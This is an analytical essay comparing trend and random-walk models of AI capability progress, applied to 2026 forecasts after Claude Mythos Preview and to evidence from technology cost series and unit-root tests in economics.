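Under the trend model, the six years are the time until the trend line crosses 4,096. The first system to score that high will probably arrive sooner, because some systems land above the line. With four systems a year and a scatter of half a doubling, there is a 47% chance that one has reached 4,096 by three months before the line does, and a 74% chance by the crossing. With twelve systems a year and the same scatter, the first one typically arrives five months before the crossing. With four a year and a scatter of a full doubling, it typically arrives nine months before.

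An outlier can reach a threshold early even if it has no effect on later systems. The trend line would take 1.6 years to reach 200, but the system that scored 256 passed that level today. Under the trend model, a lucky system brings forward the date when each threshold up to its own score is first reached, but doesn't change the dates for higher thresholds. Conjecture's graph marked the first "lethal" AGI. If one such system is enough to cause a catastrophe, an outlier could cause it years before typical systems reached that level.

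The random-advance model needs a small correction in the other direction, because an actual frontier moves in steps and usually overshoots the threshold. The average frontier reaches 4,096 four years after the jump. With six advances a year and exponentially distributed sizes, the advance that crosses the threshold lands a sixth of a doubling above it on average. The field needs two months to gain that much, so the first crossing comes, on average, four years and two months after the jump. With one advance a year averaging a full doubling, it comes five years after the jump on average.

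The trend model's forecast is also less uncertain when all parameters are known. With four systems a year and a scatter of half a doubling, its date for the first crossing has a standard deviation of less than five months, even six years ahead. Under the random-advance model with six advances a year, the standard deviation is fourteen months.

### The memoryless argument

When Rohin Shah criticized Conjecture's graph in 2023, his argument was that "exponentials are memoryless". It has two premises. One is that the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability. For an exponential, this means

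d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

where *C* is capability and *k* is a constant. The other is that an advance puts the field where it would otherwise have been some time later, say two years. From then on the field follows the curve it would have followed anyway, two years ahead of schedule. Every later milestone therefore comes two years sooner, and compounding adds nothing to that.

Conjecture answered with the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. If this compounds at 20% a year, it is worth far more than $2 billion after ten years. That is true, but the compounding doesn't bring later dates any further forward. Suppose the field already has $10 billion, also growing at 20% a year. The extra money takes it to $12 billion, which it would otherwise have reached in one year. After ten years, the total is $74.3 billion with the extra money and $61.9 billion without it. The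 field is still exactly one year ahead, although the difference has grown to $12.4 billion.

Conjecture added that in ten years' time the same $2 billion would add only 3% to the total and save about two months. Shah asked why a discovery should be worth the same number of dollars at both dates. If it raises investment by a fifth whenever it comes, it always saves a year.

The argument holds for any curve, exponential or not, whose speed depends only on its current level. Another commenter thought that a small early gain might bring milestones forward by more if growth were faster than exponential. As an example of such growth, suppose the next doubling takes twelve months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. A jump of two doublings today would bring every later milestone forward by 22.8 months. The same jump ten doublings later would save only about eight months.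 Early jumps save more time than late ones on such a curve, but neither saves more than the time the field would have needed to make the same progress.

The premise about speed is weaker because of the slow-growing inputs Christiano listed. If a lucky discovery in 2026 takes the field to a level it would otherwise have reached in 2028, the field still has the chips and staff of 2026, so the next steps may take longer than they would have in 2028.

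The commenter who raised the faster curves also described two extremes. In the first, a button instantly completes half of the research remaining before AGI, but progress then pauses for as long as that research would have taken, so AGI arrives on the original date. In the second, the only thing missing is an unused ability of existing systems, and whoever draws it out brings AGI forward by the entire remaining wait. The first extreme applies only if somebody is nearly certain to make the same advance later anyway, and making it early doesn't attract money or produce further ideas.

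Christiano thought the effect varies with the type of advance. Ideas such as RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting are quick to put into practice, so finding them early saves little time. By the same reasoning, an early gain in something that takes years to build would last longer.

The permanent effect can also exceed the original gain. If the jump to 256 attracts enough money to raise the drift from 1 to 1.1 doublings a year, reaching 4,096 takes 3.6 years instead of four. People who agree that exponentials are memoryless can therefore still disagree about the date, depending on whether they expect the jump to use up easy gains or attract funding for new ones.

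One commenter guessed that capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of progress toward advanced AI, and that the rest comes from computing, experience with products, trained people and the like. If so, a year's worth of capabilities research done overnight would bring advanced AI less than four months closer, even if the whole gain lasted.

### How forecasters treated jumps in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes forecasts of when an "automated coder" will arrive. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. On 2 April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

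Part of the reason was that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from five and a half months to four, which brings a threshold ten doublings away fifteen months closer. He also lowered the threshold. He had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", which Anthropic had released in February. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. Neither the trend model nor the random-advance model includes this effect, where the date moves closer because a forecaster lowers the threshold in response to a new system.

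Five days later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. In its system card for the next model, Opus 4.7, it put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line through its earlier models. That line rises by 13.6 points a year, so the lead was worth about five months of progress. On tests of hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. These intervals are wide, so even a forecaster who is sure that the whole lead will last cannot predict to within several months how much sooner later thresholds will come.

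Many readers were alarmed when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of about sixteen hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, doubted that there was much of a surprise. He objected that the chart covers only software tasks and requires success only half the time. He wrote that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, a broader measure, citing a graph by Ramez Naam. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also reported that outside estimates put Mythos on trend.

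If Marcus is right, it hardly matters for this release whether we model progress as a trend in time or as a series of random advances. But Naam's graph rests on Anthropic's own scores, which he converted to the public scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. If a company had been behind, its new model can be far above the company's own trend line but close to the industry's. The industry's line is the relevant one for estimating when anyone will reach a threshold. The conversion may also contain mistakes, since *Over eight months of progress in two* found that at least one older model's score on the graph did not match its public score.

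Marcus also objected to extending such lines at all. He calls this the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after a baby that doubles its weight in four months and would be absurdly heavy by college age if it kept doubling at that rate. The objection applies equally to both models, since both assume the average pace will continue.

Anthropic tested whether the pace had increased by fitting a line with a bend in it, and the result depended heavily on where it put the bend. With the bend at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. With the bend one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times. The forecast in the worked example also depends on which changes are used. At the last year's pace of three doublings, 4,096 is sixteen months away, but at the average pace of the last two years, two doublings a year, it is two years away. When the bend comes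 just before an outlier, a jump in level looks like faster growth, and the forecast then depends mostly on a single score.

*Over eight months of progress in two* considered a lasting acceleration, in which the time horizon would double every month from April and systems could complete tasks of more than five working years by the end of 2026. But it concluded that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. One possible reason was its size. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new, larger tier, so Anthropic may have used more computing than its own trend would imply. In that case, later models could fall back towards the trend. Anthropic instead credited human research, without publishing the details. If that is right, more of the gain should last, because later models could use the same findings.

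Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old line. This fits the view that Mythos was an outlier, but nine days is too short for one model to help build the next, and Opus 4.7 probably belonged to a smaller tier. A later model similar in size to Mythos would be a better test. In the worked example, a typical system next year scores about 128 if the jump was an outlier, 512 if it lasts, and 1,024 if it lasts and the drift has also doubled.

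In August, the AI Futures Project kept most of the jump from Mythos Preview out of its estimate of the pace of progress. The project had begun to forecast from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain from using AI (uplift minus 1) had grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the second survey was about Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for this gave a doubling time of about three and a half months, as if the same rise had taken about a year. The project's forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

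By November the group had changed its mind about the pace. METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from inside the company. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% interval for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training computing could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this.

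In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They concluded that their model had been wrong and began looking for the mistake.

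A jump of two doublings brings a later date forward by two years at most, while doubling the drift halves the remaining wait, however long it is. In the worked example, the jump moves the date from six years away to four, and doubling the drift as well would move it to two. If AI is now speeding up AI research, an advance also raises the drift, so its effect on later dates grows with time.

The evidence for a faster pace is better than in April because it no longer depends on one model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but he thought the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models ruled this out. Yet METR's central estimate is almost the same as the 1.86 times that Anthropic published in April with the earlier bend. In *Quickly, There's No Time*,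 Mowshowitz asked whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph, and argued that many should have moved their dates months earlier. He thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was possible but less than 50% likely.

A faster rise in an index brings forward only the thresholds on that index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of indexes with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The length of the real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict, and the gap was widening.

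## What independence means and how to test it

To judge how much of a jump will last, forecasters can look at what followed earlier jumps. If the frontier usually stays flat for a long time after a large advance, ordinary systems are catching up with an outlier. If the next advance is as soon and as large as usual, the gain has lasted. Forecasters would see the second pattern under *independence*, meaning that the size and timing of earlier advances don't change the odds for later ones.

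Independence covers several claims. With a list of dated advances, a researcher can check five of them separately:

- The size of an advance is unrelated to the gap before it, meaning the time since the previous advance.
- Its size is unrelated to the gap after it.
- Its size is unrelated to the time since the series began.
- Its size is unrelated to the size of the previous advance.
- Successive gaps are unrelated to each other.

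All five hold in the random-advance model. The usual check is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero if two quantities have no linear relation. Two quantities can have zero correlation without being independent. For example, some large advances might set off a rush of further work while others exhaust their field. Both very short and very long gaps could then follow large advances, and the correlation between the size of an advance and the gap after it could still be zero.

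A field can also violate independence without following a trend. If one discovery makes several others possible, advances come in bursts, so a recent advance raises the odds of another. The gains from each advance still last. Evidence against independence therefore supports the trend model only if the dependence is the kind a trend produces.

### What each model predicts

The trend model makes a prediction for each claim. In the running example, with four systems a year and Gumbel scatter of half a doubling, large advances tend to end far above the trend line, so the gaps after them tend to be long. The correlation between the size of an advance and the gap after it is 0.63.

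The gap *before* an advance is much less useful, because two effects work against each other. A long gap gives the line more time to rise, which favors a larger advance. But most long gaps happen because the old record was unusually high, so the line had further to climb. With Gumbel scatter the two effects cancel exactly, and the correlation between the gap and the size of the advance is zero. With normally distributed scatter, advances after long gaps are slightly larger on average.

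Successive gaps are also independent with Gumbel scatter, and the correlation between the sizes of successive advances is only −0.08. The sizes don't change with time either, once the first few systems have appeared. In Korzekwa's version of the trend model, where luck matters less as scores grow, advances would become smaller and more frequent.

The table compares these predictions with those of the random-advance model and of a model with a limited stock of ideas. The limited-stock model assumes that researchers tend to find the large ideas first and that search effort stays constant. The last row applies to data with one system's score per year.

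| Correlation between | Random-advance model | Trend model | Limited stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and gap before | 0 | 0 | Negative |
| Size and gap after | 0 | 0.63 | Negative |
| Size and time since the start | 0 | 0 | Negative |
| Size and previous size | 0 | −0.08 | Positive |
| Successive gaps | 0 | 0 | Positive |
| Successive yearly changes | 0 | −0.5 | Weakly positive |

Of the five claims, only the one about the gap after an advance distinguishes a trend from random advances in practice. A researcher needs about eighteen advances to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.63 at the 5% significance level. At the example's rate of about two advances a year, collecting that many takes more than nine years.

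### Evenly spaced scores

Many datasets contain a score for each year instead of a list of advances. A researcher can then compare each yearly change with the next one, which gives the *lag-one correlation*. In the trend model, with drift *b* and scatter *e*, two successive changes are

*b* + *e*(*t*) − *e*(*t* − 1)  and  *b* + *e*(*t* + 1) − *e*(*t*)

This year's scatter, *e*(*t*), raises one change and lowers the next by the same amount, so the covariance of the two changes is minus the variance of the scatter. Each change contains two scatter terms, so its variance is twice that of the scatter. The correlation between successive changes is therefore −1/2. In a random walk, each change contains only its own random amount, so the correlation is zero.

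For the cases in between, the equation that Farmer and Lafond applied to technology costs gives a lag-one correlation of

*θ* ÷ (1 + *θ*²)

If half of each surprise lasts, *θ* is −0.5 and the correlation is −0.4. If a tenth lasts, the correlation is −0.497, which nobody could distinguish in real data from −0.5, the value when nothing lasts. The correlation can therefore show that most of a surprise fades, but not reliably whether a small part remains.

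The value of −0.5 applies to the scores of individual systems. The frontier cannot fall back after a lucky system, so its changes reverse less sharply. In the running example, the trend model gives a lag-one correlation of −0.41 with yearly readings of the frontier, but only −0.15 with quarterly readings. While a record stands, several quarters in a row show no change, and these zeros make the reversal look weaker, so the same frontier looks more like a random walk when it is read more often.

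### Too few advances

With ten yearly changes, chance typically moves the estimated lag-one correlation by about 0.3 in either direction. Subtracting the average change, which is calculated from the same ten numbers, also lowers the estimate by about 0.1 on average. So a random walk can easily produce an estimate of −0.4. A researcher needs about 26 changes to distinguish a true correlation of −0.5 from zero with 80% reliability.

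Two chemicals in Farmer and Lafond's data show how unstable the estimates can be. Their cost series for phenol and acrylonitrile each cover fourteen years, and both costs fell by about 8% a year. The estimate of *θ* is −1 for phenol, meaning that none of a surprise lasts, and 1 for acrylonitrile, meaning that a surprise eventually doubles. The difference may be real, but fourteen points each are too few to justify looking for a reason.

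Advances vary so much in size that a single breakthrough can determine the sign of a correlation across fifteen of them. Researchers can reduce its influence by comparing the ranks of sizes and gaps instead of their values. They should also count how many comparisons they make. Checking five claims for each of four technologies takes twenty comparisons, and at the 5% level one of these should be expected to show an apparent relation by chance alone.

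### Missing advances and chosen release dates

If small advances go unrecorded, larger jumps appear to follow longer gaps, even when advances are independent. In the earlier example, tiny unrecorded improvements supply half of a drift of one doubling a year, and three recorded advances a year, averaging a sixth of a doubling each, supply the rest. The frontier therefore rises by half a doubling a year between recorded advances, and a researcher who subtracts one recorded level from the next attributes that rise to the later advance. An advance then appears to average a third of a doubling after a four-month gap and two-thirds after a full year.

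If the recorded sizes are exponentially distributed, the correlation between an advance's size and the gap before it is 0.71, even though every advance in the example arrived at random. A researcher would probably detect this correlation with thirteen advances and might conclude that progress had built up while each advance was delayed. The correlation between size and the gap after an advance doesn't have this problem, because any unrecorded rise during that gap is counted in the size of the next advance.

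Records of early years are often sparser than those of recent ones. If people remember only the large advances from a technology's first decade but record nearly all of those from its third, advances will appear to get smaller over time, as if researchers had already found the best ideas.

Developers also choose when to release their systems. If a company's best internal model improved by exactly one doubling a year, but the company released models at irregular times, the size of each released advance would be proportional to the gap before it, and the correlation between the two would be 1. Outsiders would see irregular jumps even though the underlying progress was smooth. A company that holds a model back until it clearly beats the competition also removes small advances from the record.

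Competition can hide the pattern that a trend would produce. If progress follows a trend, a longer gap should follow a large advance. But a very strong release may push rivals to release their own models early, which shortens that gap. The two effects could cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero between the size of an advance and the gap after it, even in a field that follows a trend. Dating models by the end of their training would help, but outsiders often don't know that date.

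### Averages and fitted lines

Averaging a random walk over each year makes its successive yearly changes positively correlated, because a jump partway through a year appears partly in that year's change and partly in the next. Farmer and Lafond cite Working's *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages* (1960) for this effect.

If each year's figure is the average of *n* equally spaced readings of a random walk, the lag-one correlation is

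(*n*² − 1) ÷ (4*n*² + 2)

When a random walk is averaged over each year, the correlation between one year's change and the next is 0.17 with two readings a year and 0.25 with twelve or more. A forecaster who didn't know about the averaging would take 0.25 to mean that a surprise eventually moves the series by 127% of its initial size, when the true figure is 100%. A teaching page from San José State University recommends using the value at a fixed point in each interval, such as the end, which removes the problem.

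Averaging may have affected some well-known early findings. Stock (1994) recounts in *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends* that in 1948 Orcutt examined yearly data on the US economy and found that, for many series, including output, investment and consumption, about 0.3 of one year's change carried over into the next. Such figures are normally totals for a whole year, so averaging alone could account for most of the 0.3.

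Fitting a line to the data can make a random walk look like a trend. A least-squares line runs through the middle of the points, so some must lie above it and some below. Nelson and Kang (1981) showed in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* that subtracting a fitted line from a random walk leaves what looks like a slow wave, with its strongest cycle lasting 0.83 times as long as the whole series.

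That is a cycle of about eight years on a ten-year chart, and nearly seventeen on a twenty-year chart of the same process. The cycle's length depends on the amount of data, not the technology. Nelson and Kang's simulations also suggested that correlation between successive changes makes little difference here. A frontier that rises above its fitted line for a few years and then returns to it is therefore poor evidence for the trend model, because a random walk does the same.

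### Tests of whether surprises last

Economists faced the same choice of models for national output, which also rises roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If output follows a trend, it returns to its old path after a recession. If it is closer to a random walk, the loss from a recession is at least partly permanent. Economists call the permanent case a *unit root* and use a unit-root test to check whether the data can rule it out.

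The common version, the Dickey–Fuller test, predicts each value from the one before it and a straight line in time. If surprises fade, a value above the line tends to be followed by one closer to it, so the coefficient on the previous value is below one. If surprises last, the coefficient is one. The test divides the difference between the estimated coefficient and one by its standard error. The estimate tends to fall below one even when surprises last, so the test needs stricter cut-offs than an ordinary t-test.

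Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, applied the test to 14 long annual US series, some covering about a century. According to Stock, they could not reject a unit root in 13 of them. Many economists took this as evidence that most shocks to the economy are permanent. But the test assumes that shocks last unless the data strongly contradict this, so a failure to reject may only mean that the data are too weak to rule it out.

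Defenders of the test replied, reasonably, that any test struggles to separate a permanent effect from one that takes decades to fade, but nobody planning for the next ten years needs to separate them. Rudebusch (1993), in *The Uncertain Unit Root in Real GNP*, checked whether the test was weak only in such harmless cases. He fitted a trend model and a unit-root model to quarterly figures for US output per person from 1948 to 1988. Both fitted about equally well. After five years, 15% of a surprise remained in the trend model, while in the unit-root model the effect had grown to 159% of its original size.

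He then simulated 10,000 histories from each model and ran the Dickey–Fuller test on each history. The test value for the real data was −2.98. The simulated values were at least that low in 15% of the unit-root histories and at least that high in 22% of the trend histories. The real result would not be surprising under either model, so forty years of quarterly data were not enough to tell whether a shock had almost vanished after five years or had grown by more than half.

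Rudebusch also corrected the models for a known bias that makes surprises in short samples appear to fade too quickly. The correction raised the share of a surprise remaining after five years in the trend model to 37%, still far below the share in the unit-root model. *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series* (1992) reports that unit-root tests fail in the same way for many other economic series.

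Capability indexes for AI cover only a few years, and Farmer and Lafond considered most of their technology series much too short for these tests. But the comparison with output is not entirely fair. A surprise in output fades over several years, while in the simple trend model one system's luck has no effect on the next, and that immediate reversal is easier to detect. Output is a better comparison for the slower process that Christiano described, in which a lead shrinks as other inputs fail to keep up.

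A change in the trend itself causes a different error. Suppose a score rises by one doubling a year for five years and then by two a year for another five, with no random variation. Its yearly changes have a lag-one correlation of 0.7, because nearly every change is followed by one of the same size. If scatter of half a doubling is added to the scores, the effect of the bend almost cancels the trend model's usual −0.5, and the correlation is close to zero, as in a random walk.

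Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that a longer series does not solve this problem. Standard tests cannot reject a unit root if the series fluctuates around a trend with one break. Perron allowed a drop in level at the crash of 1929 for Nelson and Plosser's series, and a change in slope after the oil shock of 1973 for postwar output. With these breaks, he rejected a unit root for most of the series, including 11 of Nelson and Plosser's 14. He concluded that the crash and the oil shock were the only shocks with lasting effects.

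That conclusion depends on the choice of breaks. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* describes a form for postwar output in which the trend has one slope up to some date and another afterwards. An analyst who can place the break anywhere will often find a date that makes the rest of the series look like scatter around a line. For this reason, Zivot and Andrews objected in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock* to how Perron treated his two dates. Anthropic's April 2026 estimate of its own acceleration had the same weakness.

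Perron's approach also only partly answers the forecaster's question. Looking back, an analyst can call a large, lasting jump a break in the trend and treat all other deviations as temporary, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump doesn't yet know whether it is a break or temporary.

### The AI Impacts test

AI Impacts ran a simpler check, which Korzekwa described under Conjecture's post. The group compared the proportional size of advances with the time since the start of the trend and the time since the previous advance. It has separately compiled a dataset of discontinuities, which are advances far larger than a technology's past trend would predict.

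Korzekwa's two sentences about the result are inconsistent. He first wrote that AI Impacts "did not find evidence that the fractional size of advance was independent of" either measure. He then wrote that, "in other words", a large advance seems to have "no effect on the (fractional) rate of progress at later times", which would mean the two are independent.

Read literally, Korzekwa's first sentence means that AI Impacts looked for signs of independence and found none. Sizes might then depend on elapsed time, or there might have been too little data to tell, but neither possibility supports his second sentence. He may instead have written "independent" where he meant "dependent". In that case, AI Impacts found no sign that size varies with elapsed time, and Korzekwa inferred that a large advance does not slow the ones after it.

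The second reading fits his argument much better. He offered the data as a reason for caution about Christiano's claim that faster progress now means slower progress later. If progress continues at its usual proportional rate after a large advance, the gain lasts, which would be evidence against Christiano's claim. A finding that the size of an advance depends on elapsed time would give no obvious reason to doubt that claim.

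Even on this reading, the comparisons can't support the conclusion. In the table of predictions, both the trend model and the random-advance model give zero correlation between an advance's size and either the gap before it or the time since the start. AI Impacts therefore couldn't have determined which model was closer to the truth, even if it had measured both correlations perfectly and found them to be zero. It could have done so by comparing each advance's size with the gap *after* it, but Korzekwa didn't mention that comparison.

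His phrase "rate of progress" is also ambiguous. In the trend model, a lucky system doesn't change the slope of the underlying trend, so in that sense a large advance doesn't affect the rate of progress there either. The models differ only in how soon the frontier rises again after a large advance.

Korzekwa cautioned that the work was unpublished and "super preliminary". He said that the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and that the group had done nothing close to rigorous statistics. Most of the trends it studied were roughly exponential, so he warned that a technology approaching the point where growth slows might behave differently. He also said that his views might change, because he had asked Bing Chat about the question the day before and got economics papers that looked, at a glance, much better than what he had found himself. AI Impacts had not taken the work further because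 he doubted that the answer mattered enough to the wider debate, and he asked readers to tell him if they disagreed.

He did not say how many advances the group had examined, and a negative result from a small sample is weak evidence. Suppose the group had compared the size of each advance with the gap that followed it, for ten advances in a field that follows the trend model. The true correlation would be 0.63, but a test at the 5% level would miss it about half the time. If the ten advances had shown a correlation of zero, the 95% interval would still run from about −0.63 to 0.63. To make a case for independence, a researcher needs enough advances for that interval to exclude the correlation that a trend would produce.

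## Whether surprises last: evidence from technology costs

No single technology has a long enough record to settle whether surprises last, so Farmer and Lafond pooled many. They gathered yearly costs for 66 products, from beer and black-and-white televisions to transistors and DNA sequencing, and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, such as crude oil and nuclear electricity. Of the remaining 53, 39 are chemicals and metals, many of them from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Progress in these series means falling costs, so a good surprise is a cost below the forecast.

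### Forecasts from every past year

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by hindcasting, which means making the forecasts that someone could have made in each past year. For each year, they used only the latest six yearly costs, averaged the five changes between them to estimate the drift, and extended that drift from the latest cost. They forecast the cost one year ahead, two years ahead and so on, up to twenty years, and compared each forecast with the actual cost. A fourteen-year series such as phenol's yields 36 forecasts, and the whole dataset yields 6,391.

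Five changes are too few for a good forecast, but a short window leaves more years to test. Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the standard deviation of the five changes used to make the forecast, so that they could combine errors for volatile products such as memory chips with errors for steady ones such as milk.

If costs follow a random walk, the variance of the forecast error *τ* years ahead is *τ* + *τ*²/*m* times the variance of one yearly change, where *m* is the number of past changes used to estimate the drift. With five past changes, the multiple is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for a forecast twenty years ahead.

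If costs follow a trend, surprises don't add up, and the scatter of only three years matters. The average of the five changes depends on just the first and last of the six costs, because the ones in between cancel. The scatter in those two years throws the forecast off, and the actual cost has its own scatter in the target year. On the same scale, the total is

1 + (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*) ÷ *m*

which is 1.24 at one year and only 21 at twenty.

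The size of the errors at long horizons is the evidence for whether surprises add up. Their growth pattern alone can't settle this, because both formulas contain *τ* + *τ*²/*m*. The table gives the average squared error for several values of *θ*, which sets how one year's surprise affects the next year's change.

| Share of a surprise that lasts | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
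| None (*θ* = −1, the trend model) | 1.2 | 3 | 21 |
| Half (*θ* = −0.5) | 1.2 | 4.4 | 37 |
| All (*θ* = 0, a random walk) | 1.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 125% (*θ* = 0.25) | 1.2 | 13 | 137 |
| 163% (*θ* = 0.63) | 1.2 | 16 | 171 |

### Simulated copies of the data

The 6,391 errors are far from independent. For example, a forecast made in 1980 for 1990 and one made in 1981 for 1991 share nine of the ten years they cover and four of the five changes used to estimate their drifts. An ordinary significance test would treat their errors as independent.

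Farmer and Lafond therefore simulated thousands of copies of the dataset. Each copy contained artificial cost series with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, and all the series shared one chosen value of *θ*. They ran the same forecasts on every copy to find the range of average errors that chance would produce if that value were correct.

The actual errors were about twice as large as a *θ* of zero predicts, well outside the range for 95% of the copies. A *θ* of 0.63 matched them at all twenty horizons, though only barely at one year. A second test, which compared the whole distribution of errors with the predicted one, gave p-values of 16% to 21% for 0.63, about 1% or less for 0.25, and even lower for zero. Farmer and Lafond did not report a test of −1, the trend model's value, but it would fit much worse than zero because predicted errors shrink as *θ* falls.

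When *θ* is positive, a surprise tends to be followed by a further move in the same direction rather than a return to trend. At *θ* = 0.63, the correlation between successive yearly changes is 0.45, so a good year tends to be followed by another.

The simulated technologies vary independently of one another, but real chemicals share raw materials and energy prices, so the real data contain less information than the simulations assume. In an extreme case, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) estimated in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that the solar installation costs of 42 countries contain only as much information as five independent series. Costs of different chemicals are surely less alike than solar costs in different countries. Still, the comparison of average errors rejected 0.25 only weakly, and only for forecasts up to six years ahead. Correcting for the shared variation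 might overturn that result, but is less likely to overturn the rejection of zero, which was stronger.

Forecasts would also get worse if the trend's slope changed. To raise the squared error at twenty years from 21 to 171, the later slope would typically have to differ from the estimated one by about 0.6 of a standard deviation of the yearly changes. For a product whose cost falls by 10% a year, that means a later decline of about 4% or 16% a year. Changes of that size are possible, but with such a trend a forecaster could hardly expect costs to return to the old trend line.

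### How much one good year adds to the next

The figure of 0.63 is an indirect estimate. Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the forecast errors, so anything else that makes forecasts worse, such as a changing drift, raises it. They also estimated *θ* directly from each technology's yearly changes. Of 45 usable series, 35 gave a positive value, and the average was 0.27, or 0.25 when they gave more weight to technologies with more forecasts.

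Yearly averaging could account for nearly all of that, because it gives even a random walk a *θ* of about 0.27. Some real momentum may remain, since not every series consists of yearly averages and short series bias the estimates downwards. But averaging cannot account for the evidence against the trend model, because if the scatter around the trend is independent from month to month, the yearly averages still have a *θ* of −1.

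Farmer and Lafond left out eight technologies whose estimates were almost exactly 1 or −1, which they took as a sign that the estimation had failed. Five of the eight were at −1: beer, phenol, paraxylene, carbon black and sorbitol. Short series often produce these extremes when the true value lies in between, and the longest of the five covers only eighteen years, so these five are poor evidence for a trend. However, leaving out all eight raises the average, which is 0.19 over all 53 technologies.

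In a third approach, Farmer and Lafond used the latest surprise to adjust the forecasts. The best value of *θ* was 0.26 for forecasts one year ahead, 0.40 for two years and 0.66 for ten. If a single *θ* described the process, the best value should be about the same at each horizon. The increase suggests that the effects of a surprise build up over several years, or that the drift changes. Even at one year, the adjustment reduced the errors by only a few percent.

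Farmer and Lafond could not establish whether their model is well specified, and they thought it likely that *θ* differs between technologies. In the running example, the threshold of 4,096 is 3.5 years away if *θ* is 0.25, 2.7 years away if it is 0.63, and 4 years away if it is zero. The cost data do not determine which value is best, but all three give a time far from the trend model's 6 years.

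### Surprises that fade slowly

The trend model in the table assumes that a surprise disappears at once. Christiano's argument implies a more gradual return to the trend. Unit-root tests cannot reliably detect such a return in series this short, and Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors have a similar weakness.

Suppose costs return to a trend, but 85% of any deviation remains after one year and 20% after ten. The average squared errors would be 1.3 at one year, 9.5 at five and 80 at twenty, close to the random walk's 1.2, 10 and 100. With only six years of data, a forecaster mistakes part of a temporary deviation for drift and extrapolates it, so the long-range errors are large even though the deviation fades. The study is therefore strong evidence against an immediate return to trend, but much weaker evidence against a slow one.

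A longer window better distinguishes the slow return from the random walk. With sixteen past changes and a forecast sixteen years ahead, the error is 18 under the slow return and 32 under the random walk. Farmer and Lafond tried windows of up to sixteen changes, and the errors shrank roughly as their model predicted. But forecasting sixteen years ahead from sixteen changes requires 33 years of data, and only six of the 53 series are that long: milk, transistors, memory chips, solar panels, aluminium and magnesium.

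Costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years. This could happen if costs slowly return to their trend after unusually fast declines, or if ideas for reducing them become scarcer, but there are few forecasts at such horizons. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes the opposite error in a test on six energy technologies, where both expert judgements and statistical models tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

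### Starting from the line or from the latest cost

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study, assumed that costs follow a trend. It compared six formulas for the costs of 62 technologies, including a steady exponential decline over time. The researchers fitted each formula to all the data before a given year and forecast from the fitted line, even if the latest cost was far from it. They considered starting forecasts from the latest cost, but kept the fitted lines because earlier researchers had presented the formulas that way. The forecast errors therefore measure how well trend lines predict costs, but not whether costs return to those lines.

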